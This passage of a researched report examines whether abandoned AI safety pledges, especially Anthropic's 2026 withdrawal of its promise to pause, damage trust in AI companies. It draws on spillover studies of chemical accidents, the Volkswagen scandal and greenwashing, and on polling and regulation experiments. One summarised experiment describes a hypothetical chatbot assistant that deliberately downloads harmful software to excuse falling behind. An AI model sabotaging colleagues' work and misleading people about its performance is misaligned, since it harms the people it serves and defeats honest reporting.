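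Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's open withdrawal to the two alternatives they considered, although their first reaction had been rather negative. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have kept the promise and used the exception for reckless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without publishing more in return.

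Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument took place, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with dropping it. But Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy constrained them, and he thinks a company that breaks its promises should answer for it. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had earlier told another sceptic online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the limits were and never claimed that Anthropic would not change them. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time.

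Mowshowitz answered Karnofsky most directly. He argued that only the anger that follows a broken promise enforces a voluntary one. If critics suppress that anger so that companies feel free to revise, companies will have little reason to keep a promise once it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky accepts part of this, since he wants "some friction" and points out that the revision took him about a year. The remaining dispute is over how large a penalty a company should face for changing its mind, and whether a good reason should reduce it.

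Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on favourable conditions. He argued that the company had used those commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered that staff had been able to read early discussions of something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. Thomas conceded that many employees, himself included, had made the promise sound firmer than it was, and called this "pretty poor judgement". He disagreed about regulation, saying that the company had meant to test rules that governments could later adopt, and that it is better to discover that a rule is bad before it becomes law.

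The experiments with honest hypocrites seem to favour open revision, because people forgave those who admitted what they did. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results from six studies with 3,545 people in total. The studies compared speakers who said lying is never acceptable with speakers who said it sometimes is. Both then told equivalent lies. Participants often judged the flexible speaker more harshly, even though only that speaker's words matched their behaviour. They still took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker who made it would be more honest in future. American government officials expected flexible speakers to be judged more harshly.

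If the same is true of companies, a firm may gain more from an absolute promise it later breaks than from a modest one it keeps. That would help to explain why companies make promises they cannot keep. It also suggests that Karnofsky's preferred kind of policy could reduce trust in a company as soon as it is published.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because Jordan's honest hypocrites still called the behaviour wrong, whereas Huppert's flexible speakers said it was sometimes acceptable. Anthropic did some of both, since it still recommends the stricter safeguards to the whole industry but will not commit to adopting them alone. One commenter doubted that this would persuade anybody, because "it's hard to preach veganism successfully as a non-vegan".

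### Whether less trust would be a bad thing

People can agree about how a broken pledge affects trust but disagree about whether that effect is bad. Lovely, who thinks self-regulation "is and has always been a farce", has reason to want the public to lose faith in it. Malhotra's findings offer some support for this attitude. If companies can prevent a strict law by jointly promising very little, people who trust those promises may be less protected than people who don't.

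Mowshowitz regrets the loss of trust. He thinks Anthropic's reversal has made it harder for AI companies to cooperate with one another and with governments, as a shared slowdown would require. If no adequate law is coming, self-regulation is the only restraint on these companies, and distrust could weaken it.

Karnofsky says regulators might conclude from Anthropic's change that companies' statements about safety aren't credible, or that "We can't leave this up to the companies". He thinks both conclusions are mostly true, and counts the accuracy of that message in the new policy's favour. Williams and Freund reply that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

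Which view someone holds depends on how good they expect the law to be, how soon they expect it, and how much they think the voluntary pledges achieved in the meantime. A poll can measure whether trust fell after a company broke a pledge, but not whether people had trusted the company too much before.

### The questions of fact

Evidence can do more to settle five other disagreements.

1. Does the harm spread? If outsiders cannot tell companies apart, rivals should lose trust along with the company that broke its word. If people mainly resent the false signal, rivals that promised nothing should escape most of the damage.
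2. Does anyone notice? Specialists argued about Anthropic's change for weeks, but their reactions are a poor guide to those of people who have never heard of a safety framework.
3. Does distrust become demand for law? People may lose trust in companies without wanting a law any more than they did before.
4. Do officials act? They may respond to a broken promise that voters never heard about, or do nothing when most voters want a law.
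5. Which features protect a programme? If design matters, programmes with audits and penalties should keep more trust after a defection than programmes without them. If openness matters, a company that announces and explains a change should lose less than one that gets caught.

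## Whether one company's failure damages its whole industry

One company's conduct can harm or help the reputation of others in its industry, an effect called spillover. Much of the research on spillover uses share prices, because investors quickly judge whether one company's failure makes its rivals worth less too. Researchers have also studied car sales after the Volkswagen emissions scandal and run experiments on consumers. In most of these studies, rivals lose on average, but the closest ones sometimes gain.

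### Measuring the damage to rivals

An event study can measure spillover if researchers apply it to the companies that did nothing wrong. To work out what return to expect, Barnett and King estimated how each company's shares had moved with the stock market over the 254 trading days before each chemical accident. The estimate consists of two numbers. One, *a*, is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move. The other, *b* or beta, is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. The abnormal return on any day is then:

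actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here is an example with invented numbers. An explosion kills a worker at company A on a Monday morning. Company B makes similar chemicals and has had no accident. Its *a* is zero and its beta is 1.2.

| Day | Market return (%) | B's expected return (%) | B's actual return (%) | Abnormal return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
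| Tuesday | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Wednesday | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Thursday | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Friday | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Total | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The market ended the week roughly where it began, but B lost 1.2 per cent. If B was worth $10 billion, its shareholders lost about $120 million.

A single result like this proves very little, because B might have lost a big customer that week. Researchers need many companies and many accidents so that unrelated news averages out. Barnett and King had 30,751 pairs, each with one accident and one company not responsible for it. The five-day figures had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, many times the average effects they were looking for.

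Estimates of the damage also depend on what a company's shares are compared with. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economics consultancy Brattle, gives the example of two chip makers, Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel makes AMD's shares rise, an industry index that includes AMD will rise as well. Measured against that index, Intel will seem to have lost more than it did. Barnett and King avoided most of this problem by comparing each chemical company with the whole stock market.

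### Chemical accidents before and after Responsible Care

Accidents reduced the value of other companies that had a plant in the same narrow category of the chemical industry as the plant where the accident happened. After an accident that injured three or four employees, about the average, these companies lost 0.15 per cent of their value. If an employee died, they lost a further 0.83 per cent. Across all the pairs, however, the companies that were not responsible did slightly better than expected, by 0.14 per cent. Accidents at large companies did less harm to other companies than accidents at small ones, perhaps because large companies have better public relations.

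The losses changed a lot over time. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, an accident cost other companies in the same category an average of about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, roughly the average loss for the companies responsible for accidents over the whole study. From 1990, the loss was negligible.

The increase after Bhopal fits what people in the industry said at the time. A Monsanto manager complained that even minor spills had become front-page news. Insurers also became warier of anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public, which gave careful companies a practical reason to worry about their rivals' accidents.

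The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable of the three. Only about 4 per cent of the pairs come from that period, which probably means a handful of accidents. The later fall rests on much more data, but many other things changed around 1990. Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the fall and found no clear effect of the time since the disaster.

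Barnett and King's better evidence comes from comparing accidents at member companies with accidents at non-members. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the American trade association lowered other companies' stock returns by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. That difference disappeared once the programme began. After Barnett and King allowed for this, they no longer found a clear improvement for the industry in general. Investors seem to have changed how they reacted to accidents at member companies in particular.

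However, when another company had an accident, investors marked members down about as much as non-members, which suggests they did not see membership as a sign of a safer company. The programme therefore helped companies that had never joined it, and each member was partly paying to protect its competitors from the effects of its own accidents.

### How a programme can protect a reputation without improving conduct

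Studies of Responsible Care's early years found that members did not cut pollution any faster than other companies. Investors still worried less about members' accidents, and Barnett and King suggest that communication explains why. The programme required companies to talk to local officials and residents about the risks of their plants. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising.

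A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said afterwards, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." He still thought an accident was possible, but he had seen how the plant tested its products and monitored its air and water, and he valued the company's openness. When an accident did happen at a plant like this, it gave local officials less new information, so they had less reason to demand new rules for the whole industry.

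The industry also became better at responding to accidents. The association expanded an emergency centre that connected firefighters and other responders with experts on the chemicals involved, and large companies helped small ones. Joint lobbying could have had a similar effect on share prices. If investors thought the association could stop a new law, they had less reason to sell, even if the public was as angry as before.

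Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Their study covers accidents that happened while the chemical companies' promises were still in place, not abandoned pledges. Those promises may have helped to calm people, and a company that withdraws its promise takes away some of that reassurance. The study therefore cannot show what would have happened if a large member had publicly quit Responsible Care.

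### The Volkswagen scandal

In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) examined how the scandal affected other German carmakers in the United States, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Because Volkswagen had sold the cars as clean, this case is closer to a broken promise than a chemical leak is.

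The researchers used two methods. In the first, called difference-in-differences, they compared how sales changed after the scandal at the other German companies and at carmakers from other countries. A recession or a rise in fuel prices would have affected both groups, so a gap that opened between them is more likely to come from the scandal. In the second, they modeled how buyers choose between cars, given their prices and features.

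The researchers needed the model because the scandal could have affected sales in several ways. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen presumably bought a BMW instead, which would hide part of any damage to BMW's reputation. Other buyers may have stopped buying diesel cars, which would hurt companies that sold them even if nobody distrusted those companies. The researchers estimated which cars people treat as substitutes so that they could calculate these effects separately. In the 2019 working version of the study, damage to reputation was the main cause of the German companies' losses. The move away from diesel added to those losses, and customers leaving Volkswagen offset part of them.

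In the published version, the damage to reputation lowered the value buyers placed on the other German companies' cars by an average of $2,057. It also cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6 per cent compared with what the researchers estimate they would have been without the damage. Internet searches and the tone of Twitter posts also suggested that people had come to think worse of German cars.

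This loss is far larger than anything in the chemical study, although the two figures measure different things. The scandal was also enormous, and it contradicted a reputation for engineering that German carmakers shared. Buyers seem to have grouped companies by nationality, even though BMW competes with Japanese and American brands as well as Volkswagen. The "industry" that a scandal damages may therefore be any group of companies that people already think of together.

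### Greenwashing and other brands

Researchers cannot repeat a large scandal with the details changed, but they can do this on a small scale in experiments. In *The spillover effect of greenwashing behaviours*, Wang, Ma and Bai (2020) ran three studies, with 377 participants in total, on greenwashing, or presenting a company as better for the environment than it is. When one brand greenwashed, participants became less willing to buy green products from other brands in the same industry.

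This was partly because participants began to suspect the whole industry of greenwashing. This suspicion put them off a brand less if they already liked it. A company's own good reputation may therefore give it some protection, which membership of Responsible Care did not give chemical companies.

The participants reported what they intended to buy, and intentions often differ from purchases. The studies averaged about 126 people each, so their results are less certain than those from a large trial. But greenwashing is close to the subject of this report because it is a misleading claim about a company's own conduct. Participants became suspicious of companies that had done nothing wrong, which counts against the idea that people punish only the company that gave the false signal.

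### When rivals gain

When a company fails, other companies can gain its customers. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* describes a study in which Naumovska and Lavie looked for the companies that benefited, using 242 American software firms between 1991 and 2001. During that period, the US financial regulator took action against 16 firms for misleading investors. The accused firms lost about 31 per cent of their value over three days, and their rivals lost about 2 per cent on average.

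The researchers then measured how far each rival's products overlapped with those of the accused firm, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They sorted the products into 464 functions, which are much narrower than normal industry categories. Rivals with a moderate overlap lost more than those with very little. Above a certain point, the losses shrank as overlap increased, and rivals with an overlap above about 0.9 gained. Only five or six of an accused firm's roughly 76 rivals were that similar to it.

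Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the closest rivals after an accusation, but banks and insurers did not. Naumovska and Lavie conclude that less expert investors assume guilt by association, while experts work out which rivals will gain the accused company's customers. The exact turning point is uncertain because the study covered only 16 cases and few rivals were above it.

This seems to contradict the chemical study, where the most similar companies lost the most. The results may differ because the failures affected customers differently. An accident at a chemical plant gives customers little reason to leave unless it interrupts supply, but it can lead to new safety rules for every similar plant. Fraud at a software company makes customers wonder whether the company will survive to support its products. The chemical study also used broader categories, which probably grouped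 direct competitors with companies that only used similar processes.

*Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that when a company was accused of fraud, its rivals gained in industries with little competition and lost in highly competitive ones. In an industry with few companies, each rival can expect a larger share of the customers who leave the accused company. Spillover mattered more when the accusation was severe, and it hurt rivals more when outsiders found it hard to see how those rivals were run.

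Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, describe investors' reasoning as two steps. Investors first suspect that the problem is common in the industry, then judge how likely each company is to have it. This helps explain why transparency can protect a rival. Even if investors already suspect the industry, good evidence about a company can clear it at the second step.

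Rivals are therefore most likely to lose when a failure seems to reveal something they share with the failing company and nobody can easily check whether they really do. The risk is greater after a recent disaster, or when officials are likely to respond with one rule for everyone. Rivals are most likely to gain when customers want to leave the failing company, can easily replace its product, and have only a few places to go. Both effects can happen at once, as they did to the German carmakers, and the net result depends on which is larger.

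### How far this applies to AI

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Nobody had been hurt, unlike in an accident, and the company announced the change itself, whereas fraud usually comes to light because somebody exposes it. The withdrawal was mild compared with the events in these studies, so the spillover should probably be smaller than after Bhopal or the Volkswagen scandal.

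Anthropic attributed its withdrawal to pressure from less careful competitors, a pressure its rivals also faced. Anyone who accepts that explanation has reason to think any AI company would find it hard to keep a promise to stop while others continue. By contrast, xAI's failure to publish a safety framework on time is little evidence of how Google manages its deadlines. Withdrawals that a company blames on competition are therefore more likely to damage trust in the whole industry than failures that look like one company's carelessness.

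Share prices would be a poor way to test this. Anthropic was privately held when it withdrew the promise, so it had no share price. Google, Microsoft and Meta were publicly traded, but their large businesses outside AI would dilute any effect. More fundamentally, dropping a promise to pause removes a possible limit on sales, so the decision could raise a company's share price even as it reduces public trust in the company.

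When one AI company fails, its rivals seem likely to gain, because a few well-known companies build the most advanced models and people can switch chatbots in minutes. Customers reacted quickly to events four days after Anthropic's withdrawal. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it refused to loosen its limits on military use, and OpenAI announced a deal to take its place. The next day, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

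Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use, reported that American users deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as on the day before. From then until 3 March, average daily deletions were three times as high as in the previous 30 days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775 per cent that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

These figures show that many customers distinguished between two AI companies and rewarded one at the other's expense. They aren't evidence of how people react to an abandoned pledge, because customers were reacting to an unpopular contract OpenAI had signed. Anthropic also attracted customers by standing up to the government, so its gain did not come only from OpenAI's loss. Download figures also leave out people who distrust both companies and use neither product.

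People may find AI systems harder to tell apart than the companies that make them. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked 720 Americans to read about an assistant at work that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant disrupted colleagues' work by deliberately downloading harmful software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

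Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.93 among those who had read about the harmful chatbot and 2.74 among those who had read about the harmless one. Reading about a harmful human assistant also made people more suspicious of human assistants in general, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

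In a second experiment, 684 people were asked about all AIs and all humans, and the assistant was given a name, Ezal. One bad AI still made people think worse of AIs in general, but one bad human no longer affected their view of humanity. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports a similar pattern for ordinary errors. In four experiments, people generalised more from an AI's mistake than from a comparable human mistake, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its errors.

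Neither set of experiments tested companies. Ezal had a name but no maker, and participants could not compare it with a rival they already knew and liked. The AI itself also caused the harm, whereas a company's managers decide to drop a pledge. The results are more relevant to cases where a model causes harm after its maker has weakened a safeguard. People may then blame AI in general, and other companies would lose trust even if they had kept their promises.

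In its August 2018 annual report, Microsoft listed as a business risk that controversial data practices "by Microsoft or others could impair the acceptance of AI solutions" (quoted in *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). Companies list many unlikely risks in such reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show how much Microsoft worried about its rivals' practices.

The evidence suggests that how much one AI company's failure damages the others will depend on who is reacting. Customers can switch companies, and many moved to Claude over one weekend in February 2026. They either had not heard about Anthropic's own broken promise or did not mind it enough to stay away. Voters who want a new law and officials who draft one usually have to treat the companies as a group, so a company that gains users from a rival's failure could still face stricter rules because of it.

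## Whether the public notices when a pledge is dropped

Companies' voluntary targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions provide a large test of how often people find out about a broken promise, because hundreds of these targets ended in the same year.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from businesses. 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320, or 31 per cent, never reported an outcome.

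Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. In 2017 the airline announced that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 per cent from the 2013 level by 2020. In 2020 it left that target out of its financial statements and set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

The researchers could check 117 of the companies whose targets had vanished, and 63 per cent of those would have missed their targets. That is about 74 failures, nearly as many as the 88 that companies disclosed, even though the researchers could check little more than a third of the vanished targets.

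Even the disclosed failures were hard to find. Lu and her colleagues located sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. Only 26 acknowledged not fully meeting the target, and only 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about its failure. A search of two news databases found coverage of just three companies' failures. All three had admitted the failure in their own reports, so journalists seem to have relied on what companies chose to disclose.

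Meeting a target attracted little attention either. The 633 companies that did so were the subject of only 14 news articles, six of them linked to the companies' own press releases. New targets, by contrast, received wide coverage, and the agencies that rate companies on their environmental record treated them as good news.

Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, trading volume or the tone of its media coverage. Nor did it significantly harm its environmental ratings or lead to more shareholder proposals. Lu and colleagues suggest that this was because so few people knew about the failures. But investors may also have known and not cared, since missing a target usually cost a company nothing. The three failures that made the news are too few to show what happens when a failure is well publicised.

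Most companies that missed a target kept the credit for their promise without being publicly exposed, unlike the hypocrites in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues. Customers still cannot look up the companies whose targets disappeared. Lu told Columbia News Service that an agreement with CDP prevents the researchers from naming them.

### How many people had heard of the company

Journalists reported it when companies dropped the best-known AI pledges, but that coverage may not have reached many people. No pollster seems to have published results on whether Americans knew about a dropped AI pledge or whether it changed their opinion of the company.

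The closest evidence on whether the public notices is a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, the day after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned the poll and reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Morning Consult asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Only 12 per cent of respondents had heard "a lot" about it, and 56 per cent had heard not much or nothing. The revision to a technical safety policy probably reached fewer people, because the dispute involved a public ultimatum from the defense secretary.

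Many Americans had not heard of Anthropic. In mid-March, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, gave 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which they had heard of. At least 92 per cent had heard of each of the largest technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, compared with 74 per cent for OpenAI, 47 per cent for Anthropic and 15 per cent for xAI. Few respondents were guessing, since only 1.8 per cent ticked Moros, a company the researchers had invented. In April, half of American adults said they were not familiar with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

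People who have never heard of xAI cannot hold its missed deadlines against it, though many of them presumably know Elon Musk. Google's deletion of its weapons pledge had a much larger potential audience. Anthropic's potential audience was smaller and unusual in its politics and education. Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of the company, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with no education beyond high school.

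### Trust in businesses that use AI

Each spring since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The table shows the share who answered "a lot" or "some" alongside the six abandoned pledges described earlier.

| Survey | Share who trust businesses (%) | Pledges abandoned since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 21 | – |
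| April–May 2024 | 23 | None of the six |
| May 2025 | 31 | OpenAI's promise of computing power; Google's ban on weapons work; xAI's deadline; Google's safety report; OpenAI's limit on risky releases |
| May 2026 | 27 | Anthropic's promise to pause |

The figures up to 2025 come from Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey 2025 Report* (2025), and the latest from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Trust rose by 8 points in the year companies abandoned five of the pledges and fell by 4 points in the year they abandoned one. The broken pledges presumably did not raise trust, and it might have risen further if companies had kept them. But the jump in 2025 would be hard to explain if dropped pledges had much influence on this measure.

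The fall in 2026 is also small enough that chance alone might explain it. Gallup's margin of error in 2025 was 2.8 points. If it was the same in 2026, the margin for the difference between the two years is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points, which is close to the size of the fall.

Opinion shifted more among adults under 30. The share who trusted businesses fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Over the same year, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent. Fear of unemployment seems a more likely cause of their distrust than a change in one company's safety policy.

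Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, so people may have been thinking of their bank or their employer. Opinion of business in general also worsened. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives fell from 65 to 61 per cent, the same 4 points. Distrust of the federal government also rose, from 69 to 74 per cent, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026).

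### Trust in the AI companies themselves

Morning Consult asks about AI brands by name, so its polls come closer to measuring trust in the companies that made the pledges. Its net trust score is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) reports that the average score for ten brands, including OpenAI, Gemini, Meta AI, xAI and Anthropic, rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

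The timing counts against the idea that dropped pledges drive these numbers. Average trust nearly doubled during the ten months when Google deleted its weapons pledge and released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, xAI missed its deadline and OpenAI weakened its framework. The decline began about four months before Anthropic's withdrawal. Laughlin links it to layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. Those explanations also rest on timing alone, but they are consistent with it.

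Changes in trust in individual brands do not match the companies' records of broken promises either. In the year to April 2026, xAI lost 5.5 points of net trust, but Perplexity, an AI search company that made none of the six pledges, lost 5.4. OpenAI lost 2.2. Google's Gemini gained 6 points, more than any other brand. However, the comparison starts in April 2025, so it excludes any trust Google lost immediately after deleting its weapons pledge that February.

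Anthropic's trust score rose 1.4 points in the year it withdrew its pledge. In March and April 2026, 17 per cent of Americans trusted the company, 9 per cent distrusted it and 73 per cent had no opinion. People with no opinion count for neither side, so a little-known company's score tends to stay near zero whatever it does.

This poll may have been too small to detect a loss of trust over the broken promise. If one in ten of the people who trusted Anthropic had come to distrust it for that reason, trust would have fallen by 1.7 points and distrust would have risen by the same amount, a net loss of 3.4 points. Morning Consult's monthly samples range from 700 to 5,000 people for each brand in each country. With 5,000, the margin of error on a change from one April to the next would be about 2 points, so the loss would have been visible if nothing else had changed. With 700, the margin would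 be about 5 points, and the poll could easily have missed the loss.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A difference between two polls combines the effect of the dropped pledge, the effect of everything else that happened between them, and chance differences in who answered. The polls on Anthropic provide little evidence of the pledge's effect because the other two were probably at least as large.

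One possible remedy is to compare the change at one company with the change at others, as Bachmann and colleagues did for German carmakers. The other nine AI brands lost an average of 1.7 points over the year, so Anthropic did about 3 points better. If the same events had affected every brand equally, this would suggest that the broken promise did Anthropic no harm.

But the Pentagon dispute, which was in the news on the day of the withdrawal, affected Anthropic in particular. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that, two weeks later, nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters polled sided with Anthropic against the defense secretary. Anthropic could have lost several points over its safety policy and regained them by refusing to loosen its limits on military use. A gain of 1.4 points is compatible with either that explanation or nobody having noticed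 the policy.

The comparison also assumes that the withdrawal did not affect trust in the other nine brands. If Anthropic's broken promise made people distrust the whole industry, the comparison would understate the damage, and the stronger the spillover, the larger the error would be.

Anthropic's high position in another ranking has a similar problem. In May 2026, three months after its withdrawal, it came 15th for reputation among 100 of the most visible companies in the United States (Axios, 2026). This suggests that the withdrawal had not disgraced the company with the public, but nobody knows whether it would have ranked higher in January, because 2026 was the first year the pollsters included it (The Washington Times, 2026).

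### Polls that can serve as a baseline

Pew Research Center finished a survey on 23 February 2026, the day before Anthropic's change. The center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share was the same as in 2024, even though companies had abandoned four of the six pledges since the end of that year.

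The total stayed stable because two changes cancelled each other out. Among Republicans and people who lean towards them, the share with little or no confidence fell from 60 to 53 per cent, while among Democrats it rose from 59 to 65 per cent. A broken promise could explain this only if it affected the parties in opposite ways. The change of president in January 2025 and the industry's closeness to the new administration seem more plausible causes. A poll that reports only the national total can therefore miss a real loss of trust in one group.

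In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic, and only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, so a later round could at least show whether trust has fallen from this baseline, although 15 per cent leaves little room for a drop.

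Trust was already low before companies began breaking their pledges. In August 2023, less than three weeks after the first companies signed the White House commitments, 82 per cent of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). At that point companies had not broken any of the six pledges, and had not yet made three of them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June 2026 that 24 per cent of likely voters preferred company-led safety standards to government-led ones. The institute ran both polls, but the questions are too different to show a trend.

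This supports the view that most people never had much faith in self-regulation, but it does not show that they expected these particular failures. Americans may have carried over their distrust from social media companies, or they may want someone other than the seller to make the rules. In May 2026, Laughlin showed people 32 statements about AI companies, and only 13 per cent agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do. None of the statements was about whether the companies keep their promises.

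Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center could have run a better test when they surveyed 1,330 adults about AI on either side of Anthropic's withdrawal, but they did not ask about trust in AI companies. They interviewed one group between 17 February and 1 March and another between 9 and 20 March (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Even with the right question, the survey could have detected only a large effect. Each group had a margin of error of about 5 points, so a difference of less than about 7 points between them could have been chance. Some members of the first group also answered after 24 February. A good test would need several thousand people in each group, questions that name Anthropic and its rivals, and a question about which news respondents had seen. Researchers could then compare people who knew about the dropped pledge with people who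 knew only about the Pentagon news, although people who follow safety policy probably already differed from the rest. Randomly assigning people to read about one event or the other would avoid that problem.

### Reactions among people who follow AI closely

Staff, campaigners and researchers did notice. When Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025, Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet workers' union, told WIRED that the deletion was "deeply concerning". AlterNet quotes her complaint that Google consulted neither employees nor the public. She said employees had long felt that the company "should not be in the business of war".

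Campaigners also remembered why Google had made the pledge. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the American privacy group EPIC recalls that Google wrote its principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a Defense Department contract. For people who had taken part in that dispute, the pledge was a concession they had won, so they had more reason to resent its removal than someone who first read about it in 2025.

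The response to Anthropic was more mixed. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called the change the "removal of a core safety commitment" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. But on the day Anthropic withdrew the commitment, AI researchers were applauding the company on social media for standing up to the Pentagon, according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). Even specialists divided their attention between the two events.

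When Anthropic dropped its pledge, some experts drew conclusions about the risks of AI rather than about whether the company could be trusted. Chris Painter is policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes him as saying that the company thought it needed to enter "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He called this further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who reasons this way may become more worried about AI, and perhaps more supportive of outside control, without thinking less of the company.

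These are individual reactions that journalists and organisations chose to publish, so they cannot show what most employees or researchers thought. Indifferent people had little reason to comment.

Share prices give a more complete record of investors' reactions, but it is no easier to interpret. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 8 per cent in the week Google deleted its weapons pledge. The Express Tribune's *Google drops promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance tools* (2025) attributes the fall to disappointing earnings, which Alphabet reported just after the change. Barnett and King excluded cases like this from their study of the chemical industry.

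## Whether broken promises make people want laws

Someone who loses trust in a company over a broken promise may still not want a law, or may have wanted one all along. Researchers have studied how far losing trust leads people to want laws, mostly in environmental policy. In these studies, they show people descriptions of voluntary action, or accusations that it is a sham, and then ask which laws those people would support.

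### How promises weaken support for a law

Voluntary action can reduce support for a law, an effect called pre-emption. If a promise has this effect, breaking it might restore the lost support, but probably wouldn't raise support above its original level.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, measured pre-emption among voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States. Audubon, a bird conservation society, helped them reach the activists. Participants rated their support for a strict rule on each of six environmental issues, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink, using a 100-point scale. Some participants read that companies were already taking voluntary action on the problem. The researchers varied how many companies took part and how much they did.

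When every company in the industry took part, support for the strict rule fell by 10 to 11 points among the public, 9 to 11 among officials and 11 to 20 among activists, depending on the version of the programme. When only half the companies took part, support hardly changed. The programmes were fairly modest compared with the strict rules.

The result for activists is surprising because they seem the most likely to suspect a company's motives. If they supported the rules more strongly to begin with, their support may have had more room to fall. But activists organise the campaigns that pressure legislators, so an industry that calms them gains more than one would expect from such a small group.

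### What one departure would do

Malhotra and his colleagues ran a follow-up experiment with 608 officials to find out how nearly complete participation had to be. The table shows the results.

| Companies taking part | Fall in support for the strict rule | Support (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | – | 45 |
| 55% | 1 | 44 |
| 75% | 5 | 40 |
| 95% | 8 | 37 |
| 100% | 13 | 32 |

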